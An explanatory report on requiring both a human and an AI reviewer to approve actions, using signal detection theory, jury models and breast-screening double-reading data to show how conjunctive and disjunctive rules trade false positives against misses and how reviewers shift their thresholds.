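# Requiring both a human and an AI to approve: effects on error rates and on reviewers' diligence

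## What it means to require two approvals

A two-approval rule allows an action only after two reviewers have each looked at the case and approved the action. Firms have long required two signatures on large payments, and hospitals have long had two nurses check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it. More recently, one of the two reviewers is often an AI system.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes an example from software, the review of changes to the AI company Anthropic's programming assistant. Programmers propose each change as a "pull request", which takes effect once it is merged into the main version of the code. AI agents look for bugs in every pull request, a separate AI pass looks for security problems, and an open finding from either one blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts the change by risk and determines whether zero,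 one or two people must also approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, so a change to them is merged only if the AI reviewers have no open findings and a person approves it.

Requiring two approvals raises three questions: whether the second approval stops bad changes that one reviewer would have let through, how many good changes it blocks or delays, and whether the person still reads the code carefully, knowing that an AI has already reviewed it. How strictly the AI reviews may also change, because people choose how much evidence it needs before it objects, and they may choose differently when they know a human check follows.

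### Two rules and two kinds of error

A positive verdict is one that triggers an action, such as merging a change or calling a patient back for tests. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the action happens only if both reviewers give a positive verdict. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, one positive verdict is enough. Medical statisticians call the AND rule "believe the negative", because a single negative verdict blocks the action, and the OR rule "believe the positive" (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

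A false positive is a positive verdict on a case that did not warrant one. A miss is a negative verdict on a case that did. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) contain estimates that show both. Suppose one reader examines the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1,000 women, 7 of whom have cancer, and decides whom to recall for further tests:

| | Reader says recall | Reader says no recall | Total |
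|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 2 (misses) | 7 |
| No cancer | 50 (false positives) | 943 | 993 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases warranting a positive verdict that receive one, here 5 out of 7. (The guideline's figure is 75%, but the table rounds to whole numbers of women.) Specificity is the share of cases not warranting a positive verdict that receive a negative one, here 943 out of 993, or 95%. Even at that specificity, 50 of the 55 recalled women have no cancer, because healthy women vastly outnumber those with cancer.

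If a second reader is added and everyone's verdicts stay fixed, the effect depends on the recall rule. A conjunctive rule, which requires both readers to choose recall, can only move women from the left column to the right. Some false positives disappear and some of the five detected cancers may become misses, but the rule can't add a false positive or detect a cancer that the first reader missed. Under a disjunctive rule, one reader is enough for recall, so women can only move from right to left, and no false positive is removed and no new miss is created. How many women move depends partly on how often the two readers err on the same cases.

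That argument depends on holding everyone's verdicts fixed. If either reader becomes less careful because the other exists, the columns change for a reason unrelated to the rule, and none of the guarantees apply.

The two rules also create different amounts of work for the second reader. Under a conjunctive rule, the second reader needs to see only the cases that the first called positive, 55 in the table. Under a disjunctive rule, the second reader needs to see only the other 945. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* applies this to abnormal call rates (ACRs). A second look at normal screens will probably raise the rate, and a second look at abnormal ones will probably lower it. Because Canada had few radiologists to spare, the Partnership judged the second look at abnormal screens more realistic there. However, a reader who receives only one kind of case knows the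 first reader's verdict before opening the image.

### Two approvals to clear are one approval to flag

Suppose a screening programme sends a woman home only when both readers call her mammogram normal. Either reader alone can then have her recalled. The two descriptions are equivalent by one of De Morgan's laws: "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". The programme's rule is disjunctive when described by its recalls and conjunctive when described by its clearances.

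The names of the errors also depend on which verdict counts as positive. If recall is the positive verdict, a false positive is a healthy woman called back for tests, but if clearance is, it is a woman with cancer who is sent home. Sensitivity and specificity swap too. "Requiring two approvals reduces false positives" is therefore true of both rules, but it means fewer healthy women recalled when both readers must approve a recall, and fewer women with cancer sent home when both must approve a clearance. A manager who isn't told which verdict needs both readers might expect fewer recalls and get more, so anyone writing about such a rule has to name that verdict every time.

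The same goes for a circuit board on a production line, or for a software change:

| Case | Takes both reviewers | Takes only one | Cost if both wrongly approve | Cost if one wrongly objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | Sending the woman home | Recalling her | A cancer goes on growing | A healthy woman has needless tests |
| Circuit board | Passing the board | Pulling it off the line | A faulty board ships | A sound board goes to repair or scrap |
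| Software change | Merging it | Holding it back | A bug reaches users | A sound change waits |

A factory could instead have a camera system inspect every board and a person re-examine only the ones it rejects, with the power to overrule it. A board is then scrapped only if both reviewers reject it. Either can pass it alone, the camera system by accepting it or the person by overruling a rejection. Staff could fairly call both layouts "double inspection", but the one in the table lets fewer faulty boards through and wastes more good ones.

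When a change needs approval from both a human and an AI, the AI's objection is enough to stop it, even if the human approves. AI objections already stop changes in software. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, reports that the AI code reviewer at Cloudflare, an internet company, blocked 16,000 merges in four months.

Whether an AI's approval is needed in addition to a person's or can replace it depends on easily overlooked details, such as how many approvals a project requires. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants two reviews from its security team on every change to its authentication files, which control who can log in. That rule for merging is conjunctive, and both reviewers are people. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced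 that administrators of the code-hosting service could let its AI, Copilot, submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off by default. If a project requires two approvals and has one human reviewer available, that person and Copilot must both approve, which makes a bad merge harder. If it requires only one, either can approve the merge alone, so the rule is disjunctive and a bad merge becomes easier.

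The documentation for a similar product, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, describes both arrangements. A team can require one person's approval on its test data after the AI's review passes, so both must approve. But where GitHub requires only one approval, the AI can provide it, and the change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it. The author can also count as one of the human approvers, so a policy that requires "two people" may result in only one independent reader.

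### How European breast screening combines two readings

Breast screening in Europe has used two readers for decades, and its procedure mixes the two rules. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, set out the Norwegian version, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years:

1. **Two readings.** Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Each gives each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer).
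2. **Agreement or disagreement.** If both give only scores of 1, the screen is negative and the woman waits for her next invitation. A score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to a consensus meeting.
3. **Arbitration.** The two radiologists discuss the images and either recall the woman or dismiss the case. If they can't agree, they consult a third.
4. **Recall and biopsy.** A recalled woman has further tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for the laboratory, though extra imaging is often enough to rule cancer out.
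5. **Follow-up.** Researchers count the interval cancers, which come to light after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The Norwegian definition also takes in cancers found more than six months after a false-positive screen.

The follow-up step is slow because a missed cancer may take two years to surface, whereas a false positive shows up as soon as further tests find nothing. Some interval cancers are not the reader's mistake, because the tumour was not visible at the time of the screen. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

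Other programmes vary the steps. In England, where women are screened every three years, Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) allowed either a single third reader or a small panel to settle disagreements. In *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) use "arbitration" for a single third reader and "consensus" for a group, but found that other authors use the terms interchangeably. They found no study comparing the accuracy of the two methods. This report uses "arbitration" for both.

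Programmes also differ over whether the second reader works blinded (without knowing the first reader's verdict). At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion. The study simulated using an AI as the second reader. Clearing a woman at the first stage required a "no recall" from both the human and the AI, and disagreements went to simulated arbitration.

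Recalling only the women whom both readers flag would miss the cancers that only one reader catches. Of the 3,024 cancers that screening detected in the Norwegian study, 697 (23%) had a normal score from one of the two radiologists.

Recalling on any flag has the opposite problem. The European Commission's guideline group points out that it necessarily lowers specificity. In the Norwegian data, readers flagged about 50,000 of 487,118 women, and consensus meetings recalled 19,780 of them. The gap is unusually wide because a flag in Norway can be a score of 2, which means only "probably benign", rather than a recommendation to recall the woman. In the studies that Hackney and colleagues reviewed, arbitration cut recalls by 18% to 41% compared with recalling on any flag.

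Mammography recalls do sometimes require two readers to agree, when the aim is to reduce recalls. *Simple interventions reduce mammography recall rates*, an article on AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, covers a study that used this rule. The recall rate fell, but it fell further when radiologists reviewed their own past recalls, with no second approval.

Most European programmes take the middle course, which uses two readers, A and B, and an arbitrator, C. If every flagged case goes to C, either reader can get a woman's mammogram a closer look, but she is recalled only if C agrees. If only disagreements go to C and two matching flags mean automatic recall, the rule becomes a majority vote of the three. Some of the sites in the multi-vendor study worked this way, while others also sent cases that both readers had flagged to arbitration. Hackney and colleagues describe two studies in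 which meetings reviewed such cases and overturned 17.9% and 10.7% of them.

Either way, the arbitrator never sees a mammogram that both readers cleared. Public Health England noted in its guidance that arbitration can raise specificity but therefore cannot raise sensitivity above what the two readers have already achieved. It can, however, lower sensitivity. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian study, 735 arose in women whom both radiologists had cleared, and 117 in women whom a reader had flagged but the consensus meeting had dismissed.

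A second approval is easier to get when any one of several people can give it. In one Dutch study in Hackney and colleagues' review, when only one reader wanted to recall a woman, an arbitration panel recalled her if any member thought it necessary, so the reader needed just one panel member to agree.

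## How two approvals change error rates when effort stays the same

Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how many false positives a second approval removes and how many misses it adds. The calculations hold each reviewer's effort fixed and vary only the approval rule, the reviewers' thresholds and the overlap between their errors.

### Evidence, thresholds and d′

Suppose a reviewer sums up everything suspicious about a mammogram in one number, the strength of the evidence for cancer. An AI usually computes such a score explicitly. A radiologist doesn't, but the theory treats the radiologist's impression as if it were a score.

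Women with cancer get higher scores on average than healthy women, but a faint tumour can score lower than a harmless cyst. When plotted, the scores form two overlapping humps, one for women with cancer and one for healthy women. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on lapses of attention, explains this simplest version of the theory in a short primer.

The reviewer gives a positive verdict when the score passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of the cancer hump above the threshold. The false-positive rate, which equals 1 minus specificity, is the share of the healthy hump above it. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women, and raising it does the reverse. As long as the humps overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

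The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in standard deviations. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the usual formula:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The formula assumes that both humps are normal curves with the same spread (the "equal-variance" assumption). If the spreads differ, the d′ calculated for the same reviewer varies with the threshold.

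As a running example, suppose a person and an AI each flag 85% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. Each has a d′ of 1.04 + 1.28, or 2.32. The round rates keep the arithmetic easy, but the d′ is realistic. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) modelled single readers from 3.2 million screening examinations. The readers' average rates imply a d′ of about 2.1 in Sweden and Norway and 2.5 in England. Their thresholds were stricter than those in the example, with false-positive rates of 3.5% to 5.1%.

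### Two reviewers who err independently

If two reviewers each flag 85% of cancers and 10% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, both will flag 72% of cancers (0.85 × 0.85) and 1% of healthy women (0.10 × 0.10). Requiring both to flag a case therefore eliminates nine out of ten false positives but nearly doubles the share of cancers missed, from 15% to 28%.

Under the disjunctive rule, where one yes is enough, the two reviewers' rates of saying no multiply. The combined sensitivity is therefore 1 − 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.98, and the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19.

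"Independently" here means that, among women with cancer, knowing the AI's verdict doesn't help predict the human reviewer's, and the same is true among healthy women. Across all women, the two verdicts still agree far more often than they would by chance, because both reviewers respond to cancer. Anyone measuring the overlap in their errors therefore has to measure it separately for women with cancer and healthy women.

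If the reviewers err independently, two approvals are also much stronger evidence than one. One reviewer's flag multiplies the odds that a woman has cancer by 8.5 (0.85 ÷ 0.10), and two flags multiply them by about 72 (8.5 × 8.5).

### Reviewers who err on the same cases

Some tumours are hard for anyone to see, and some harmless cysts look alarming to everyone. Multiplying the rates then gives the wrong answer. If the reviewers give positive verdicts at rates p1 and p2, the share of cases that both flag is

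p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

where ρ (rho) is the error correlation. It is 0 for independent verdicts and 1 for identical ones. The disjunctive rate is p1 + p2 minus this quantity.

With ρ = 0.5 for cases with and without cancer, the conjunctive rule has a sensitivity of 0.7225 + 0.5 × 0.1275 = 0.79 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Compared with independent errors, the second approval removes 45% of the false positives instead of 90%, and adds half as many misses. Two flags multiply the odds of cancer by only about 14.

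That correlation is about right for pairs of radiologists. Gommers and colleagues modelled error rates for one reader and for two readers when either can flag a mammogram. Those rates imply a ρ of 0.69 for cancers and 0.63 for healthy women in Sweden, 0.60 for both in England, and 0.47 for cancers and 0.34 for healthy women in Norway. In their model, each mammogram has a level of difficulty that both readers face, and each reader has an individual tendency to flag. The readers err independently on any given mammogram, but their errors are correlated across mammograms because they face the same difficulty.

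These estimates may overstate shared difficulty. Gommers and colleagues did not know which second readers were blinded to the first reader's verdict, and a reader who can see a colleague's verdict may go along with it. The overlap between a radiologist and an AI could also be quite different from the overlap between two radiologists.

The effect of a conjunctive rule depends heavily on which errors overlap. If ρ is 0.5 for cancers and 0 for healthy women, the rule gives a detection rate of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, which is better than the independent case. If the two values of ρ are swapped, the rates are 0.72 and 0.055, which is worse than both other cases. The best partner for a conjunctive rule therefore recognises the same cancers but raises different false alarms, so the advice to get a second reviewer who thinks differently is only half right.

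For a given average, the product of two reviewers' false-positive rates is largest when the rates are equal. Under the conjunctive rule, rates of 0.05 and 0.15 therefore give a combined rate of 0.0075, compared with 0.01 for two rates of 0.10. Under the disjunctive rule, the combined rate is instead lowest when the two rates are equal. In simulations by Gommers and colleagues, where either reader's flag counted, pairing Swedish readers with similar false-positive rates cut the pairs' rate from 4.74% to 4.50%, with no significant change in sensitivity.

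### Moving the threshold or gaining information

A programme can also reduce false positives with one reviewer, by raising the threshold for approval. Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, distinguish two ways of improving yes-or-no diagnoses: making them more accurate, and striking a better balance between true cases found and false alarms. Moving a threshold changes the balance but not the accuracy (d′). A second reviewer can add new information, but requiring both to approve also makes the procedure stricter, and people easily mistake that strictness for accuracy.

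Comparing the pair with one stricter reviewer who has the same false-positive rate tells them apart. One reviewer who cuts that rate from 0.10 to 0.01 has a sensitivity of only 0.50. Two independent approvals reach 0.72 at the same rate, so the second reviewer adds a lot. With ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer adds much less. The pair has a sensitivity of 0.79 at a false-positive rate of 0.055, and one stricter reviewer can match that rate with a sensitivity of 0.76.

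The reviewers can also lower their thresholds. Suppose the programme keeps the original false-positive rate of 0.10 and wants to find as many cancers as possible. If errors are independent, each reviewer under a conjunctive rule can flag √0.10, or 32%, of the healthy women. At that threshold each catches 96.7% of the cancers, so the rule catches 93.5%. Under a disjunctive rule, each reviewer must be stricter than before and flag only 5.1% of the healthy women.

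| Arrangement | Each reviewer's sensitivity | Each reviewer's false-positive rate | Combined sensitivity | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Both must flag, thresholds unchanged | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Either may flag, thresholds unchanged | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Both must flag, thresholds reset | 0.967 | 0.316 | 0.935 | 0.10 |
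| Either may flag, thresholds reset | 0.754 | 0.051 | 0.939 | 0.10 |
| Add the two evidence scores | n/a | n/a | 0.977 | 0.10 |

With thresholds unchanged, requiring both approvals and requiring either one appear to have opposite effects. When the thresholds are set to suit each rule, the two rules perform almost identically, and both beat a single reviewer by about nine percentage points. Choosing between the rules therefore matters much less than resetting the thresholds afterwards.

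Adding the scores does better than either rule because a verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Under a conjunctive rule, a woman is not recalled if her mammogram alarms the person but falls just short of the AI's threshold. If the programme adds the scores, strong evidence from one reviewer can make up for middling evidence from the other. When the reviewers are independent and each score is weighted in proportion to that reviewer's d′, the combined d′ is √(d1′² + d2′²), which is 3.28 here.

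The three reset figures all depend on independent errors and on the equal-variance assumption. Correlated evidence lowers them. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each kind of case, adding them gives a sensitivity of 0.918, and no rule that combines the two verdicts can do better than that. (This is the correlation between scores. The correlation between verdicts is a different number.)

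Showing a person the AI's score is also a poor substitute for adding the scores. Bartlett and McCarley had volunteers judge whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue, alone and with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. In one experiment the aid gave its verdict and a number for the strength of the evidence, and in another it gave only the verdict. The aid raised the volunteers' d′ by 0.48 with the number and by 0.55 without it, so the number brought no measurable benefit.

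In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips tried to separate the effects of strictness and information in pairs of people. Volunteers with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 20 of which contained a mass the researchers had added. Some pairs sat together and agreed on each answer. Others worked in separate rooms, and a mass counted as found if either person reported it. Both arrangements reduced misses. The researchers attribute this to the pairs who sat together being better at telling whether a mass was present, and to the pairs who worked apart having a lower combined threshold for reporting one.

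That would fit the theory, since people can pool their evidence when they talk but not when they only submit verdicts. But the support for it is weak, because each arrangement had only 12 pairs, and the gain in discrimination did not differ significantly between the two arrangements when Kunar and colleagues analysed both experiments together.

### When an avoided false positive is worth an extra miss

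Let π be the share of cases that warrant a positive verdict, C_F the cost of a false positive and C_M the cost of a miss. Suppose the second approval lowers the false-positive rate from F1 to F2 and the sensitivity from S1 to S2. Leaving aside the cost of the extra reviewing, it is worth having when

(1 − π)(F1 − F2)C_F > π(S1 − S2)C_M

The left side is the saving from false positives avoided, and the right side is the harm from the extra misses.

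In the Norwegian programme, Gommers and colleagues' figures for cancers found at screening and between screens add up to 7.6 per 1,000 examinations. At that rate, 76 of 10,000 women have cancer. With the running example's rates and independent errors, one reviewer misses 11 cancers and recalls 992 healthy women. If both reviewers must flag a woman before she is recalled, they miss 21 cancers and recall 99 healthy women. The second approval avoids 893 needless recalls and adds about 10 missed cancers, so it is worthwhile if a missed cancer is less than 92 times as bad as a needless recall.

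If half of the women had cancer, the rule would reduce total harm only if a miss were less than 0.7 times as harmful as a false positive. Rules that require both reviewers to say yes suit rare targets because there are many more chances to make a false positive than a miss.

Error correlation does not change the break-even figure, as long as it is the same in both kinds of case. For two reviewers with the same rates, the second approval lowers the sensitivity by S(1 − S)(1 − ρ) and the false-positive rate by F(1 − F)(1 − ρ). A positive correlation therefore shrinks both reductions by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. With ρ = 0.5, the second approval in the Norwegian example avoids 447 false positives and adds 5 missed cancers, again about 92 to 1.

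The answer changes when most cases deserve approval. Suppose a software team requires two approvals to merge a change, nine out of ten changes are sound, and the reviewers have the same error rates as before. Among 10,000 changes, the second approval stops 90 bad merges and holds up 1,148 sound changes. The second approval is worthwhile only if a bad merge does at least 13 times as much harm as delaying a good one, which may well be the case for a payment system but not for a prototype.

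Data alone can't determine how many needless recalls are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Writing about airport security, CREATE (2022), a US research centre, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment", which the theory then combines with the base rate and the test's accuracy.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that judgement because it counts every error equally. In the Norwegian example, the second approval raises the share of correct verdicts from 90.0% to 98.8%, but recalling nobody would raise it to 99.2%. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, give a milder example, a simulated task in which each correct verdict gained 10 points, a false alarm lost 15 and a miss lost 1. The threshold with the most correct verdicts got 84% right and averaged 7.1 points per decision, while a higher threshold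 got 82% right and averaged 7.5.

By the same reasoning, the best threshold for one reviewer is the score at which recalling the woman and not recalling her have equal expected harm. Lynn and Barrett explain that the threshold should be higher when targets are rare and false alarms are harmful. In the Norwegian example, the threshold that gives 0.85 and 0.10 is the best one if a miss is about 98 times as bad as a false positive. That ratio is just past the break-even point of 92, so adding a second approval and changing nothing else slightly increases the expected harm. If a single reviewer's threshold was already right, requiring two approvals is an improvement only with lower thresholds.

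### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz applied this arithmetic to whole organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy (a conjunctive rule), in which a project needs approval from a lower office and then a higher one, with a "polyarchy" (a disjunctive rule), in which a project that one decision-maker rejects can still be approved by another.

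If each evaluator approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The polyarchy therefore approves more good projects and more bad ones. Which structure does better depends on how common bad projects are and how much they lose, as in the break-even inequality.

A single evaluator's approval rate, p, is exactly halfway between p², the rate when two evaluators must both approve, and p(2 − p), the rate when either approval is enough. This holds for good and bad projects alike. If two evaluators with equal rates make overlapping errors, p is still halfway between the approval rates under the two rules. So if evaluation is free and the thresholds are fixed, one evaluator is never better than both of the two-person rules. If requiring a second evaluator's approval makes results worse, accepting either evaluator's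 approval would make them better by the same amount.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from further evaluation against its cost. In the running example, if the second reviewer reads only the cases that need a second verdict, the conjunctive rule takes 1,057 extra readings per 10,000 women and avoids 893 false positives, a little over one reading per false positive avoided. The disjunctive rule takes 8,943 extra readings and finds about 10 more cancers, or some 900 readings per additional cancer.

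### Juries that must agree

So far, the reviewers' thresholds have changed only when somebody reset them, but reviewers who understand the rule may change them on their own. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies this possibility in juries that must be unanimous to convict. Its model shows how the usual argument for unanimity can fail. According to that argument, requiring every juror to vote for conviction protects the innocent but acquits more of the guilty.

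Each juror in the model privately receives a piece of evidence pointing to guilt or innocence. The jurors share a standard of proof and vote once, without discussion. A single vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who wants the right outcome should therefore vote as though the others had all voted to convict. Those votes would be strong evidence of guilt, which can outweigh the juror's own doubts.

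Suppose that, as in the running example, each juror's evidence points to guilt for 85% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. Suppose also that half of all defendants are guilty and that jurors want to convict when the odds of guilt are at least 9 to 1. A juror whose evidence points to innocence divides the odds by 6, then multiplies them by 8.5 for every other juror who votes to convict on evidence of guilt.

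In a jury of two, the doubting juror puts the odds of guilt at 1.4 to 1 and votes to acquit. In a jury of three, the odds are 12 to 1, and the same juror should vote to convict. But if every doubting juror did that, votes to convict would no longer be evidence of guilt. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, doubting jurors vote to convict only some of the time. With these rates, that is 2% of the time in a jury of three and 62% in a jury of twelve.

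The jury of three then convicts 62% of guilty defendants and 0.16% of innocent ones, while the jury of twelve convicts 49% and 0.63%. The larger jury makes both errors more often. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that requiring unanimity can have this effect, and that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

The result depends on its assumptions. In a reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), Peter Coughlan added two features of real trials, mistrials and communication among jurors. He found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote on their own evidence and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other voting rule. When a mistrial is possible, a lone vote to acquit doesn't free the defendant, so a juror has less reason to suppress doubts. Arbitration in breast screening has a similar effect, since one reader's "no" doesn't settle the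 case.

### A person who adjusts to a fixed AI

When one approver is an AI with a fixed threshold, only the person can adjust. The AI's approval is equally strong evidence however the person responds, so the spiral in the jury model doesn't start. If the AI's verdict is already on the screen, the person also doesn't need to reason about hypothetical votes.

Suppose the person knows the AI's error rates, regards a miss as 98 times as bad as a false positive, and makes errors independent of the AI's. The AI's flag has multiplied the odds of cancer by 8.5, so the person needs much less evidence to agree than to recommend recall alone. The person does best to use a threshold that would, on its own, flag 97.5% of cancers and 36% of healthy women. Someone auditing only the person's verdicts would think the person careless, but the person's and the AI's verdicts together give a sensitivity of 0.83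 and a false-positive rate of 0.036.

| Arrangement | Cancers missed per 10,000 women | Healthy women recalled | Total cost, counting a miss as 98 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 11 | 992 | 2,110 |
| Both must flag, person doesn't adjust | 21 | 99 | 2,170 |
| Both must flag, person adjusts halfway | 16 | 204 | 1,750 |
| Both must flag, person adjusts fully | 13 | 357 | 1,630 |
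| Both must flag, both thresholds chosen together | 8 | 588 | 1,350 |

The adjustment is an improvement even though it more than triples the number of false positives. A manager who added the second approval to reduce needless recalls, and who tracks only those, would see them increase. The bottom row shows the further gain if whoever sets the AI's threshold also accounts for the human reviewer.

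Because the person can only veto, the combined false-positive rate can't exceed the AI's 0.10, and the combined sensitivity can't exceed the AI's 0.85. The cap on false positives is the main difference from the jury model, and it disappears if developers lower the AI's threshold because a person will check its verdicts.

A halfway shift is probably closer to what people do. In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, volunteers shifted their thresholds towards the aid's verdict, but only about half as far as would have been best. This was not a two-approval rule, because the volunteers had the final say. They performed poorly, and a mechanical disjunctive rule combining the aid's verdicts with the volunteers' unaided ones would have told the colours apart better than the volunteers did with the aid.

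People may also shift their threshold without doing this reasoning. Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They report that this effect is usually due to a stricter threshold, with little change in d′. In the running example, 0.8% of all mammograms show cancer, compared with 6% of those the AI has flagged. A person who reads only the flagged ones sees cancer about eight times as often, and may become more lenient for that reason alone.

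Leniency helps only while the person's beliefs about the AI are right. If the AI's false-positive rate drifts from 0.10 to 0.30 and the person keeps trusting it as much as before, the combined false-positive rate rises to 0.108, which is higher than the single reviewer's rate. If the person had not become more lenient, the combined rate would be 0.03. The benefit also shrinks when the person and the AI tend to make the same errors, because the person's evidence then partly repeats the AI's.

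A reviewer who lowers their threshold but still examines the whole image can tell cancers from cysts as well as before, so d′ stays the same. If the reviewer only glances at the image because the AI has already approved, d′ falls, and changing the threshold can't make up for the loss.

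## Two radiologists reading the same mammogram

The calculations so far used round numbers for the error rates. Breast screening programmes can provide actual counts instead, because they record each reader's verdict separately and later learn which women had cancer.

### What a second reader added in England

CO-OPS, a trial at English screening centres between 2012 and 2014, recorded both readers' verdicts. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of the trial's routine data, covering 805,206 women at 33 centres. The centres used arbitration when the two readers disagreed.

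| Recall rule | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's flag alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader's flag | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers, then arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The last row describes what happened to the women, and the other two show what the same verdicts would have led to under a different rule.

The second reader flagged 11,562 women whom the first had cleared, and 627 of them turned out to have cancer, which is 8.9% of the 7,055 cancers the programme found. About one in 18 of these extra flags led to a cancer, compared with about one in six of the first reader's flags. Arbitration then cleared a third of all flagged women. Overall, the programme recalled 14% fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and found about 10% more cancers. The real gain is probably a little smaller, because the first reader alone would also have recalled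 any women with cancer whom arbitration cleared.

The 627 extra cancers were, on average, less advanced than those the first reader flagged. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, made up 30.5% of them, compared with 22.0% of the first reader's. The invasive tumours averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the first reader's, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that 32.3% of the invasive cancers flagged only by the second reader were grade 1, meaning their cells looked the least abnormal, compared with 24.7% of the first reader's invasive cancers.

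These figures could mean that the second reader catches dangerous cancers early, when they are easier to treat, or that some of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman if left undetected. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues call for longer follow-up to settle the question. The answer affects the break-even calculation, because missing a cancer that would never have caused symptoms does no harm, while finding it leads to needless treatment.

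Older studies also favour two readers with arbitration. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading generally found more cancers but also led to more women being recalled. Their full paper, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, reports that double reading with arbitration instead lowered the odds of recall, by 4% to 8%, and raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% (95% confidence intervals).

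In CO-OPS, the odds of detection rose by about 10%, within that range, but the odds of recall fell by about 15%, well outside it. Taylor and Potts found that the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies, so a pooled figure is a poor guide to the effect in a particular programme.

### Recalling only the women whom both readers flag

A newer analysis of CO-OPS makes it possible to calculate the effect a conjunctive rule would have had. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) tabulated both readers' verdicts for 401,682 women at 22 centres. They included only women whose second reader did not know the first reader's verdict. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it at that screen, at the next one about three years later, or in between.

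Adding up their tables gives the following results. All four rows are calculations from the readers' verdicts, since the centres themselves used arbitration.

| Recall rule | Women recalled | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader's flag alone | 20,563 | 3,513 | 17,050 |
| Second reader's flag alone | 19,033 | 3,669 | 15,364 |
| Either reader's flag | 26,929 | 3,931 | 22,998 |
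| Both readers' flags | 12,667 | 3,251 | 9,416 |

(One cell in the published tables, 4,492, conflicts with the totals around it. The calculation uses 4,924, the number that the totals imply.)

Compared with the first reader alone, requiring both readers to flag a mammogram avoids 7,634 false positives, or 45%, but misses 262 women with cancer whom the first reader flagged, or 7%. That is 29 false positives avoided for each additional cancer missed. The running example had a higher ratio, 92 to 1, mainly because its imaginary reader flagged 10% of the women without cancer, while the first readers here flagged 4.3%.

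Compared with the second reader alone, the rule avoids only 14 false positives for each additional cancer it misses, because the second readers found more cancers than the first readers and had fewer false positives. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, noticed the same difference across the whole trial and suggested that more experienced staff may tend to read second. If so, part of the apparent benefit of having two readers comes from the second reader being better. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed eight radiologists who took turns as second reader. Two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 additional cancers that second readers detected.

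Requiring both readers to flag a mammogram also works better at a woman's first screen than at later ones. At a first screen, readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison and flag far more healthy women. The rule avoids 59 false positives there for each additional cancer missed, compared with 22 at later screens. The first-screen ratio is rough because it is based on only 51 cancers.

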